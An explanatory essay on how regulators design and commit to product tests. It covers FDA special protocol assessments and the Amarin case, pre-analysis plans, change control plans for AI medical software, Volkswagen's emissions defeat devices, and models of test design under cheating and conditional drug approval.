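A default prior would settle one part of the protocol before the trial begins. Since 1997, companies have been able to ask the FDA to settle much of the rest through a special protocol assessment, a written agreement that a trial's design can support approval. The law limits the FDA's ability to change the agreement later, so it is a form of commitment, but it covers only the trial's design and not the approval cutoff.

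### From request to agreement

Under FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), a company can ask the agency to assess any trial meant to provide the main evidence that a drug works, even a mid-stage one. Some animal studies, tests of how long a drug keeps, and trials that compare a copy of a biological medicine with the original also qualify. Clinical trials that have already started and tests of medical devices do not qualify.

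The procedure has four steps:

1. The company meets the FDA, usually after its mid-stage trials, to discuss the planned trial.
2. It submits one complete protocol with specific questions. It has to justify the choice of patients, dose, comparison treatment, outcome measures and statistical analysis, including its plans for missing data and any early looks at the results.
3. The FDA reviews the protocol, aiming to finish 90% of reviews within 45 days. It can take longer if it needs outside advice. If the company sends revisions that nobody asked for, the FDA normally treats the request as withdrawn, and the revised protocol starts a new 45-day period.
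4. The FDA sends a letter recording what it agrees to and what it does not.

A company that fails to get an agreement can revise the protocol, ask for another meeting or run the trial anyway. The FDA will then judge the results as if the company had never asked. A company that prefers a weak test can therefore run it without an agreement, so the procedure cannot replace design rules.

An agreement covers only the critical parts of the design, such as who can enter the trial, the dose, the outcome measures and the planned analyses. It doesn't mean that one trial will be enough. It also doesn't guarantee approval if the trial succeeds, since the drug may turn out to have serious side effects.

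Once the trial has started, the U.S. Code (2020) permits a change to the agreement in only two cases. Either the company consents in writing, or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness" has come to light since testing began. FDA gives four examples of such an issue:

- New data cast doubt on the agreed outcome measure.
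- A safety problem appears in the drug or others of its class.
- Doctors fundamentally change how they diagnose or treat the disease.
- The company's request contained false statements or left out important facts.

Before withdrawing from the agreement, the director must explain the reasons in writing and offer the company a meeting. The company gets another meeting after the decision and can appeal within the agency. If the company departs from the protocol, for example by switching the outcome measure, the agreement no longer binds the FDA.

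The FDA's drug center made more than 1,000 protocol agreements between 1997 and 2016 and withdrew less than 1% of them. That is reassuring for companies, but the total includes animal and stability studies, which the FDA may have had less reason to revisit. The guidance gives no approval rate for drugs with an agreement. Such a rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because companies choose which trials to submit and may be most likely to seek an agreement when a design is unusual.

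### Why the regulator gains from a fixed analysis

The agreement protects the company from a regulator that changes its mind, and the regulator from a company that changes its analysis after seeing the data. *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2024) explains why the regulator needs this protection, using a model in which the company can't invent results but can leave some out, and the regulator can't tell a hidden result from one that never existed.

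In the paper's main example, a company may have results from two test sites. Site A produces a result with probability 90% and site B with probability 50%. The company knows in advance which sites will produce results, but the regulator does not. The results are equally noisy measures of the drug's effect, and the regulator tests at the 5% significance level.

Suppose the regulator applies the standard test to whatever the company reports. If both sites produce results, the company can report A, B or the two combined, whichever looks best, and a useless drug passes about 11% of the time instead of 5%. The table compares four rules, allowing for sites that produce no results. The good drug has a true effect of two standard errors at each site.

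| Rule | Chance that a useless drug passes | Chance that a good drug passes |
|---|---|---|
| Test whatever the company reports | 7.5% | 73% |
| Require results from both sites | 2.3% | 40% |
| Count only site A | 4.5% | 57% |
| Let the company name its sites before it sees the results | 4.8% | 72% |

Requiring both sites is safe, but it fails many good drugs only because a site produced nothing. If the company names its sites in advance, nearly as many good drugs pass as under the first rule, and the error rate stays below 5%. The gap widens with more sites. With ten, Kasy and Spiess find that a useless drug passes nearly half the time if the regulator tests whatever the company reports.

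The company has to name its test sites before it sees the results. If it chose afterwards, it would name whichever sites helped its case, and the regulator could learn nothing from the choice. The company and the regulator need a plan only because they want different things.

Kasy and Spiess also conclude that the company's plan should commit it to a rule that states, for every possible set of results, whether the drug passes. The regulator checks that a useless drug would pass at most 5% of the time if the company reported everything. If the company later leaves out a result that the rule needs, the regulator assumes that result was as unfavorable to the drug as possible. The company can then use what it knows about its drug to choose a good test, but it gains nothing by hiding results.

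A good plan should also set out what will happen if some of the data never arrive. In a numerical example from Kasy and Spiess, based on an experiment about worker effort, two treatments have a 50% and a 70% chance of producing data. A simple plan that relied only on the second treatment had 26% power. A plan with separate pass marks for each treatment alone and for both together had 31%, close to the 32% of the best possible plan. An international guideline quoted in *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019) similarly calls for companies to explain beforehand how preliminary results might change their statistical model.

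Nobody can plan for everything, though, and trying takes a lot of work. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions a project whose follow-up papers needed ten more plans, totaling 368 pages. Kasy and Spiess leave the work of planning out of their model. They may also overstate how much a drug company can hide, since it would struggle to conceal a whole trial from the FDA. But within a trial, the company can still choose among outcomes, patient groups and ways of handling missing data, which creates the same problem.

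### The Amarin case

The best-known withdrawal of an agreement involved Amarin, which makes a purified fish oil called Vascepa. In 2012 the FDA approved Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to the much larger group of patients whose levels were moderately high despite statins. Its ANCHOR trial tested whether Vascepa lowered triglycerides in these patients, as a surrogate for preventing heart attacks and strokes. The FDA accepted this design in a special protocol assessment in 2009, and in 2011 Amarin announced that the trial had succeeded.

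Meanwhile, three large trials of other drugs had undermined the surrogate. In ACCORD-Lipid, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE, researchers gave patients a statin with either a fibrate or niacin. The added drugs lowered triglycerides but did not significantly reduce heart attacks and strokes.

NEJM's *FDA Advisory Panel* (2013) reports that on 16 October 2013, the FDA's outside advisers declined to recommend wider use of Vascepa without a trial that measured heart attacks and strokes directly. Amarin cut staff after the vote, and less than two weeks after it, the company disclosed that the FDA had withdrawn the agreement. FDAnews' *FDA Pulls Amarin's SPA for Vascepa Trial, Casting Further Doubt on sNDA* (2013) called the withdrawal a surprise. According to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013), the agency no longer considered a change in triglycerides enough to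 show that a drug reduced heart risk in these patients. Amarin's shares fell about 15% that evening.

Amarin asked the FDA to reconsider, but the agency refused in January 2014, and the company's shares fell another 24% (BioCentury, *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA*, 2014). The FDA still thought the evidence justified testing whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks and strokes (RTTNews, *Amarin Reports FDA Response To ANCHOR SPA Agreement Reinstatement Request*, 2014). Amarin was already running such a trial, called REDUCE-IT.

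REDUCE-IT followed 8,179 patients for a median of about five years. Of those taking Vascepa, 17.2% had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious cardiovascular event, compared with 22.0% of those given mineral oil instead. Critics argued that the mineral oil might have harmed the comparison group and so exaggerated the benefit. The FDA nevertheless approved Vascepa for reducing heart risk in December 2019, six years after its deadline for deciding on the application based on ANCHOR.

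The FDA may still have been right to withdraw from the agreement. The benefit in REDUCE-IT was larger than the fall in triglycerides would have predicted, so the drug probably worked partly in other ways. In the 2022 PROMINENT trial, another drug lowered triglycerides by about a quarter without preventing heart attacks or strokes. If the FDA had kept to the old surrogate, patients would have got Vascepa sooner, but they might also have got drugs that did nothing for their hearts. Amarin would also have had less reason to finish REDUCE-IT.

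### Binding a regulator while knowledge changes

This example illustrates the value of the right to withdraw. Suppose that when the FDA makes the agreement, there is a 0.7 probability that a drug which succeeds in the trial also prevents heart attacks. Other researchers' trials will later either raise this probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.2. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, must be 0.7, so the chance of a drop to 0.2 is 2/7, or about 29%.

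With the baseline payoffs of +1 and −1, a regulator gains 0.40 on average if it must approve regardless of the news, and 0.57 if it can withdraw after bad news. The company's chance of approval after a successful trial then falls from 100% to 71%, so approval would have to be worth 40% more to the company to justify the same trial.

The regulator's right to withdraw from an agreed protocol is valuable, but it also discourages testing. Both effects depend on the permitted grounds for withdrawal. If officials could withdraw because they had come to dislike a design, companies would face more risk even though the regulator had learned nothing new. The law guards against this by requiring that the issue behind a withdrawal be identified after testing began. But FDA interprets this to include issues found by re-evaluating existing knowledge as well as those found in new data, and the division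 that made the agreement decides whether to withdraw it.

The FDA had fairly clear grounds for withdrawing from the ANCHOR agreement, because the unfavorable evidence came from other trials after the agreement. Its timing is harder to defend, because the FDA says it should withdraw as early as possible, partly to keep patients from joining trials that can't serve their purpose. ACCORD-Lipid reported its results in 2010 and AIM-HIGH stopped early in 2011, yet the FDA waited until October 2013, when ANCHOR was long finished and Amarin had applied for approval.

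All three outside trials were already under way when the FDA agreed to ANCHOR's design. The agreement could have named them and stated what would happen if the trials failed. Amarin would then have known the risk before it paid for ANCHOR, and the FDA would have had less room to use new evidence as an excuse. An agreement can't list every surprise, so the FDA would still need a general exception.

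### What a binding agreement adds

The European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, also advises companies on trial design, but its scientific advice binds neither side. The agency can change its view without having to show that a substantial scientific issue has arisen, and a company can choose another design if it can justify the choice.

In practice, the difference from the American system may be modest. The FDA can also withdraw from an agreement when the science changes, and if a European regulator often ignored its own advice, companies would soon stop following it. The American company's extra protection is mostly procedural, since the FDA has to meet a legal test, give written reasons and hear the company's case. This protection matters most for a long, expensive trial with an unusual design. For a routine study, the company can follow existing guidance, and the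 FDA may turn down a request for an assessment.

The protection also has costs. Suppose approval would bring $1 billion in profit, spread evenly over ten years of protected sales. A 45-day review that delays the trial by 45 days would cost the company about $12 million, so the agreement has to raise the chance of approval by at least 1.2 percentage points to be worth the wait. Three rounds of review would cost about $37 million. A company that can prepare its trial during the review loses less.

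An agreement also makes the trial harder to change. A company that discovers a better outcome measure halfway through needs the FDA's written consent to use it, which may take another 45 days. If the company makes the change without consent, it loses the agreement's protection.

The effect on reviewers is less certain. They work to a deadline that the FDA accepted as part of the law under which companies pay it fees, and they rely mainly on information from the company. If they agree to a flawed design, they must later keep to the agreement or take the rare step of withdrawing from it. This could make them reluctant to agree, and refusing is easy because the company can still run its trial. The FDA's published total doesn't show whether reviewers are too willing or too cautious, because it counts agreements but not refusals.

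### Agreeing how to test later versions

A company may want to update medical software many times after approval, whereas a drug stays the same. If a company retrains an AI model that reads X-rays, the new version may perform differently, and a significant change would normally require a new application. A 2022 law lets the FDA instead approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out in advance what the company may change and how it must test each new version.

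FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

- a description of the planned changes and the performance the company expects from them
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests will keep the risks under control

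For example, a company might plan to make its software work with X-rays from a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 90% of the tumors in images that the company had not used for training. If the version passes, the company can release it without going back to the FDA. Releasing a version that failed would fall outside the plan and would generally break the law.

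A change control plan commits the FDA to much more than a special protocol assessment does. In a special protocol assessment, the FDA agrees to the design of a drug trial but decides on approval after seeing the results. Under a change control plan, it also agrees in advance that any version of the device that passes the test may be sold.

The FDA therefore restricts what a plan can cover. It wants a small number of specific changes that the company can properly test, and the device must keep its original intended use. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. A change to the plan itself will usually need a new application. Another company seeking clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to this one must compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This keeps updates that the FDA has not examined individually from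 becoming the benchmark for other products. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* would extend the approach beyond AI.

The main weakness is that the company runs the tests, judges the results and keeps the records. It can also try many versions, which causes the same problem as counting several outcomes in one drug trial. If a version no better than the old model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, testing ten such versions, each on fresh data, gives about a 40% chance of at least one pass. To prevent this, the plan has to limit the number of attempts or make the pass mark stricter with each one, and the company has to record the versions that fail as well as the one it releases.

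## Standard test procedures and tailored protocols

In a special protocol assessment, the regulator has to judge a new design for every trial. It could instead publish one test procedure and make every company use it. Companies would then have no control over the design, but one procedure is unlikely to suit every product.

Suppose a standard test has an accuracy of 0.9 on half of all products and 0.6 on the rest, and 30% of the products in each half are good. In the first half, a pass raises the probability that a product is good from 0.3 to 0.79, and the regulator gains 0.20 per application. In the second half, a pass raises it to only 0.39, which doesn't justify approval, so the regulator rejects all of these products and gains nothing. Its average gain across both halves is 0.10 per application.

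Tests tailored to each product could reach an accuracy of 0.9 on all of them. But if the regulator decides case by case, companies will again choose an accuracy of 0.7, and the regulator will gain nothing.

| Arrangement | Payoff from products that suit the standard test | Payoff from other products | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test for all | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Tailored tests, decided case by case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
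| Tailored tests, cutoff of 0.63 fixed in advance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Tailored tests, cutoff of 0.79 fixed in advance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Tailoring therefore helps only if the regulator commits to a demanding cutoff or imposes a design rule, such as a minimum accuracy. With a standard test, the regulator has already settled the design, so it doesn't need to commit to a demanding cutoff and can approve whenever the result makes approval worthwhile.

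### Pesticides, generic drugs and cars

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides which pesticides companies may sell. The tables in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Data Requirements for Pesticides* mark a study as required, conditionally required or not required for each of 12 patterns of use, such as outdoor food crops or the inside of homes. The conditions can depend on the chemical's properties or on earlier results. Tests on wildlife, for example, start with short laboratory studies, and EPA asks for field studies only if the simpler ones don't allow it to predict harm or if the potential for harm is high.

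EPA's data requirements standardize the questions studies must answer more than the methods they use. A company can use any suitable protocol, but it must follow good laboratory practice, a set of quality rules for running studies and keeping records. EPA promises not to reject data merely because the agency has since changed its recommended protocol. The requirements set no overall pass mark, so EPA has to weigh the results.

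Companies can also use the test guidelines of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Under the OECD's *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals* (1981), members accept data from one another's laboratories if the tests followed these guidelines and good laboratory practice. OECD's *Testing of chemicals* estimates that this saves about €309 million a year across 38 members and seven other countries. But EPA warns that some OECD standards, such as those for a test's length and choice of species, are looser than its own.

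For generic drugs, the FDA standardizes the method too. A company that copies an existing drug must show that the body absorbs the copy at the same rate and to the same extent as the original, which regulators call bioequivalence. FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes the usual study. Healthy volunteers take one dose of each version in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. Researchers typically take 12 to 18 blood samples per dose and calculate the drug's peak concentration and total exposure. For studies with food, the guidance suggests a breakfast of two eggs fried in butter, bacon, buttered toast, hash browns and whole milk.

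For both measures, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy to the original must lie between 80% and 125%. The estimated ratio itself must therefore fall within a narrower range. Suppose 24 volunteers take part and absorption of the same drug varies by about 30% from one dose to the next in the same person. An estimate of 100% gives an interval of 86% to 116%, so the copy passes, but an estimate of 110% gives an interval of 95% to 127%, so it fails. In this example, the copy passes only if the estimate is between about 93% and 108%.

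The same study would be useless for a drug whose absorption varied by 60%, because even with an estimate of exactly 100%, the interval would run from 76% to 132%. The company would need about 86 volunteers to match the precision that 24 gave before. The FDA therefore lets companies adjust the limits for highly variable drugs, using methods in its *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026). For drugs where a small difference in dose can be life-threatening, it also asks for a comparison of how much absorption varies with each version.

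A company could also repeat the study until its copy passed by luck, so the FDA requires it to submit every study of the same formulation, including the failures.

The standard test procedure for cars controls almost everything except the car. According to the European Environment Agency, the European Union's laboratory test is meant to represent real driving and make results comparable between vehicles. The car runs on rollers at a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. In the United States, manufacturers do most of this testing in their own facilities, and the EPA audits their data and tests some vehicles itself.

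| Regime | What the regulator standardizes | What the company still chooses | Standard for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | The list of studies for each use | The protocol, within limits | EPA's judgement of risks and benefits |
| Generic drugs | The type of study and the measures | The number of volunteers | 90% confidence interval within 80–125% |
| Cars | The driving schedule and the measurements | The car's design, including its software | A limit, such as 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per km for recent European diesels |

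### Cars built to pass the test

A company that can't change a test can still tailor its product to it. Volkswagen did this with software that recognized the American emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had run and air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars turned on their full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe.

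According to Yacobucci (2015), writing for the US Congress's research service, nearly half a million American cars had this "defeat device." The official test procedure had not caught them. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits their discovery to road measurements that West Virginia University made in 2014 with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization. In September 2015, EPA accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act and told all manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own tests, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

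Volkswagen was probably not an exception. Ten years later, ICCT (2025) reported 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions and 11 million with emissions so high that the vehicles almost certainly had a prohibited device. The cheating is inferred from exhaust emissions, which are weaker evidence than an inspection of the software. But the figures fit the wider record in Europe, where nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars rose for a long time even as the limits tightened (TU Dresden, 2025).

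### What changed when tests moved to the road

The European Union responded by phasing in a test on ordinary roads, with portable instruments on the car. In the first stage, from January 2016, the results had no consequences (ICCT, 2016). From September 2017, new models had to stay within 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and by January 2020 within 1.5 times. For a diesel with a limit of 80 mg/km, that meant 168 and then 120 mg/km.

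ICCT (2021) found from roadside measurements in Brussels that diesels from the last generation before the road test emitted five times their laboratory limit, or about 400 mg/km. Emissions from cars approved under the first and second stages of the road test were 63% and 74% lower than those of earlier cars. Starting from 400 mg/km, that gives about 150 and 105 mg/km. Both figures are above the laboratory limit but just within what the road test allowed, so manufacturers seem to have met the new test only narrowly.

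This may also explain a less encouraging result from Scotland. GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* reports that in Edinburgh and Glasgow in October 2021, most diesels approved after the road test began still emitted too much, despite large improvements. Later evidence is more encouraging. *Detected or not* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) discusses emissions from the newest diesels that are sometimes so close to zero that roadside instruments may not measure them reliably.

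The record on carbon dioxide is worse. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that real emissions exceeded official ones by 4% for cars registered in 2001 and by about 37% for those registered in 2016. A more realistic laboratory test began to replace the old one in 2017. Data from fuel meters on board later cars show a gap of 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Drivers' own records show a smaller gap of 11–12%, but it is also growing.

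Official figures therefore overstate progress. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official fall was 16% and the estimated real fall was 1%.

Nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide probably fared differently because the regulator used the road results differently for each. A car that emits too much nitrogen oxide on the road can't get approval. For carbon dioxide, the European Union improved the laboratory test and made fuel meters compulsory from 2021, but manufacturers' targets still depend only on the official values. The European Commission must assess whether to adjust each manufacturer's figures from 2030 if the gap keeps growing. Díaz and colleagues think the adjustments could start in 2027.

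A standard test can also be wrong without anyone cheating. The official emissions value for plug-in hybrids depends on an assumed share of distance driven on electricity. The actual share is much lower, and in 2023 these cars emitted about five times their official value. Transport & Environment calculates in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that they emit only 14% less than conventional cars. Such a mistake in a tailored test would affect one product, but this one understated the emissions of every plug-in hybrid on the market. The European Union is correcting the assumption in steps, in 2025 and 2027.

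### Setting the pass mark when companies can cheat

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best test for a regulator that expects cheating. In their model, a company can make its product look better than it is, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie and includes the technology, the expected fines and the damage to the company's reputation. The regulator publishes its test first and can't see whether a company has cheated.

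Suppose the regulator wants to approve cars that really emit at most 80 mg/km. Approval is worth $100 million to the company, and each mg/km it hides costs $5 million, so it will never hide more than 20 mg/km. If the pass mark is 80, the company will cheat to pass cars that emit up to 100. The regulator should set the pass mark at 60. The company will then hide 10 mg/km to pass a car that emits 70, which the regulator wants to approve, but it won't try to pass a car that emits 85, because it would have to hide 25.

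Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification. The strict pass mark corrects for the cheating, so every car gets the right decision. The drawback is that makers of cars between 60 and 80 now have to pay for cheating to get an approval they deserve.

The method becomes less reliable as cheating gets cheaper. If hiding 1 mg/km costs $1 million, a company with a car at 95 can afford to make it look like a car with no emissions, so even the strictest pass mark won't stop it. The regulator then has to remove the incentive to cheat by approving some dirty cars at random. A car that honestly tests at 95 gets a 5% chance of approval, worth $5 million, which is exactly what its maker would gain by cheating. At still lower costs, the regulator must also reject some clean cars, because otherwise too many very dirty ones would be worth disguising.

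The table is based on the assumptions that real emissions are spread evenly between 0 and 200 mg/km, that making a car look dirtier costs almost nothing, and that a company with nothing to gain from cheating does what suits the regulator.

| Cost of hiding 1 mg/km | Reading that gives the best chance of approval | Clean cars approved | Dirty cars approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 60 or below | 100% | 0% |
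| $1 million | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| $0.5 million | 0 | 80% | 13% |
| $0.1 million | 0 | 16% | 3% |
| Nothing | None | 0% | 0% |

In the last row every car can look perfect, so the test reveals nothing and the regulator rejects them all.

A real regulator is unlikely to approve dirty cars by lottery and would struggle to estimate what cheating costs. The first row is the practical part of the result. If fines and inspections make cheating expensive, a pass mark somewhat stricter than the true standard can deal with the cheating that remains. If cheating is cheap, a stricter pass mark does little, and the regulator should focus on detection, which is the only thing that works when cheating is free. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when cheating is cheap, because the more a company has falsified, the less the regulator can trust its result.

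They also find that once a regulator has committed to its test, it gains nothing more by committing to an approval rule. This supports using a standard test when the regulator can't credibly promise to stick to a cutoff.

In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study testing over time. An employer tests a worker during probation, and a bad worker can fake good results after seeing each test. A very intensive test makes faking worthwhile, so the employer can only learn slowly. If the employer can commit to its tests in advance, it does best to keep the test the same throughout probation, even when it is almost sure about the worker.

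### Exceptions to the standard test

A regulator can keep one official test and allow exceptions for products that don't fit it. In the example at the start of this section, the regulator would use the standard test on the half of products that fit it and tailored tests with a firm cutoff on the rest, for an average of 0.20. Deciding who gets an exception is difficult because every company has a reason to say that its product is unusual. A less accurate test would raise the company's chance of approval if the regulator accepted the result.

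The US Department of Energy (DOE) can waive its official test of an appliance's energy use if the test can't be used on the product or would give unrepresentative results (DOE, 2014). For example, LG asked to test clothes washers with a different table of load sizes, which sets how much laundry goes into a drum of a given volume. DOE noted that it had already proposed the same table for its revised test.

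Several rules make waivers hard to abuse. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions for waiver and interim waiver*, a waiver can change how a company tests its product but not the measure of efficiency it has to report, so buyers can still compare models. DOE's *Test Procedure Waivers* says the department publishes each petition and invites comments, which gives rivals a chance to object. A waiver lasts only until DOE amends the official test so that the waiver is no longer needed. An interim waiver, which lets a company test its product another way while DOE considers the petition, lasts 180 days and can be extended for another 180.

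A rule from December 2020 automatically granted a company an interim waiver if DOE had not answered its request within 45 business days. DOE's *Test Procedure Interim Waiver Process* (2021) abolished the automatic grant a year later and replaced it with a target of 90 days. The automatic grant protected companies from a slow regulator, but it could also let a company use its own test without anyone having checked it.

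Under pesticide rules, a company can ask EPA to drop a required study that would be impossible or useless for its product, but it has to explain why and describe any failed attempts to get the data. EPA can also demand studies that the tables don't list, and these can later become standard requirements. EPA's *Pesticides Data Requirements for Conventional Chemicals* (2007) added to the tables some requirements that the agency had been imposing case by case since 1984.

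The FDA tailors generic-drug tests itself by publishing guidance for individual products. A company that prefers another design can ask the agency about it before the study starts. This provides much of the benefit of a tailored test without letting the applicant design it. However, the regulator has to know each product well, which is easier for a copy of an old drug than for a new one.

### Which products suit which test

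A standard test works best when the regulator asks the same question about every product. All generic drugs have to match an original, so one type of study fits most of them. New drugs treat different diseases in different ways, so no single choice of patients, outcome and trial length could suit them all. Standard tests are also more useful when buyers compare products, as they do with cars and washing machines, or when companies sell the same product in many countries.

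Switching to well-controlled tailored tests raises the regulator's average payoff by 0.10 if the standard test suits half of all products, but by only 0.02 if it suits nine in ten. The smaller gain may not cover the cost of reviewing every protocol, and waivers are then the better choice. The case for tailoring is stronger for new kinds of product, because the regulator has no record from which to write a good standard, but companies' proposals for these products are also the hardest to judge. The regulator should at least require the minimum power described earlier, so that a company can't use novelty as an excuse for a weak test.

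Products that can behave differently during a test need additional checks. Unlike a pesticide, a car with software can detect test conditions and change how it runs. For such products, the regulator should vary the test conditions without warning and measure some products in ordinary use, with consequences for the company if the results differ. Tailoring the test alone would not help, since a company that designs both the product and the test can more easily fit one to the other.

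## Approving early on condition of later tests

A test may take years to finish, and some companies will not pay for it without income from sales. The regulator can respond with conditional approval, which uses two cutoffs. A product that meets the lower cutoff goes on sale provisionally while the company runs another test, and it stays on sale only if the result meets the higher cutoff.

Suppose a drug has a 0.4 probability of working, based on early trials. A final trial would show whether it works, but would take three years and cost $450 million. The drug would earn $100 million a year, and its patent would leave nine years of sales after the trial. If the company can't sell the drug during the trial, it expects to earn 0.4 × $900 million = $360 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it doesn't test. If it can, it expects another $300 million from those three years, for a total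 of $660 million, and the trial is worth running.

Suppose the regulator gains 1 for each year a good drug is on sale and loses 1 for each year a bad one is. On average, it loses 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 during provisional sales and gains 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 after final approval. Its net gain is 3.0 from a drug that it would have rejected case by case and that nobody would otherwise have tested.

Early approval works only if the company can't sell the drug without running the trial. Once the drug is on the market, finishing the trial costs $450 million and brings in $360 million on average, so the company would rather drop the trial and keep selling until the regulator stops it. If the regulator never does, the company earns $1.2 billion. The regulator can prevent this by making the company pay for part of the trial before it starts selling. Once the company has spent more than $90 million, finishing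 is worth more than dropping out, provided that the regulator ends sales after three years if there is no result.

### Selling to a share of patients

*Optimal Conditional Drug Approval* (Lopomo, Ridley and colleagues, 2024) treats early sales as payment for the final test. The regulator can't pay the company in cash, but it can choose what share of patients may get the drug during the trial, for instance by limiting approval to the sickest. In the paper's example, allowing 30% of patients to get the drug would bring the company $90 million, just enough to make the trial worthwhile, and would raise the regulator's payoff from 3.0 to 3.42.

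Only the company knows what its trial will cost, and it would exaggerate the figure to get a larger share. Lopomo and colleagues show that the regulator does best by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a single fixed share in exchange for running the test. Companies with low enough costs accept, and the rest decline. The table gives the best offers in the example when the trial's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 million to $600 million.

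| Probability that the drug works | Best share of patients | Chance that the company tests | Regulator's payoff | Payoff without early sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| 0.45 | 65% | 100% | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 100% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 84% | 85% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 37% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

At 0.6, early sales are worth having for their own sake. A drug at 0.45 gets a smaller share than one at 0.4 because its better chance of final approval already gives the company a reason to test. At 0.2, early sales do so much harm that the regulator offers little and lets most companies drop out.

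Using figures for the cancer drug avelumab, Lopomo and colleagues find that the regulator should give all patients access to a drug with at least a 58% chance of working, and give half of them access to a drug with a 27% chance. If a bad drug did twice as much harm, these figures would rise to 73% and 47%. The estimates are for one drug and use trial costs from two others, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact levels.

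The offer has to be more generous when early sales use up the company's protected time. A patent ends on a set date, but other American protections last a set number of years from approval, such as seven for a rare-disease drug. Suppose the drug in the example had nine protected years from its first sale. Selling during the trial would leave six years afterwards, worth 0.4 × $600 million = $240 million. To cover a $450 million trial, the company would need to sell to 70% of patients during the trial instead of 30%, but prices would fall three years sooner.

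### Promising an easier final test

Lopomo and colleagues find that the regulator can also gain by lowering the final cutoff, for much the same reason that McClellan's regulator makes concessions to a company about to quit. Suppose the trial will measure a drug's net benefit, which is equally likely to be anything from −6 to +4. A regulator that decides after the trial approves anything above zero, so the company has a 40% chance of approval. If the regulator promises to approve anything above −1, the chance rises to 50%. The company then expects $450 million, enough to pay for the trial without early sales. The regulator will approve some drugs that do slightly more harm than good, which cuts its average benefit from 0.80 to 0.75 a year, but without the promise there would be no trial and so no benefit. The promise has to be binding, because after the trial the regulator would prefer to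 reject a drug with a result of −0.5.

*Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals* (2025), a revised version of the paper, estimates the value of these tools for one moderately promising drug. The regulator's payoff is $187 million with neither tool, $231 million with an easier final cutoff, $270 million with early sales, and about the same with both. The easier cutoff matters more for less promising drugs. But the model assumes that every company that accepts the offer finishes its trial and that the regulator keeps its promises, and the American record gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

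### Accelerated approval in the United States

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, after AIDS activists had demanded access to drugs still in development. A company can get approval for a drug that treats a serious disease by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then verify the benefit in a confirmatory trial.

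The FDA still requires substantial evidence that the drug affects the surrogate, but it accepts weaker evidence that the surrogate matters to patients. If it is 95% sure that a drug shrinks tumors, but only 50% sure that shrinkage means longer life, the drug has about a 48% chance of prolonging life in this way.

The evidence behind early approvals is often thin. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, counted 230 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs up to August 2025. Of these, 161 relied on trials with no comparison group, and just over half of those trials had fewer than 100 patients.

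Confirmatory trials are hard to fill once a drug is on sale, because patients can get it without risking a placebo. A law passed in December 2022 therefore lets the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval. In a draft guidance, FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the agency says that it will generally do so, with exceptions for some rare diseases. It counts a trial as under way if:

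- its target completion date reflects diligent work
- the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely
- enrollment has begun

A company that has enrolled only a few patients has spent very little, so the requirement on progress and plans is the main safeguard against its dropping the trial. The FDA may ask for full enrollment before approval if recruitment would be especially hard afterward. A single trial can also support both provisional sale and the later confirmation. Early results on the surrogate support the sale, and investigators keep following the same patients to see whether they live longer.

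The law also requires companies to report their progress about every 180 days. If a company doesn't pursue its trial diligently, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval.

### Late trials and permanent approvals

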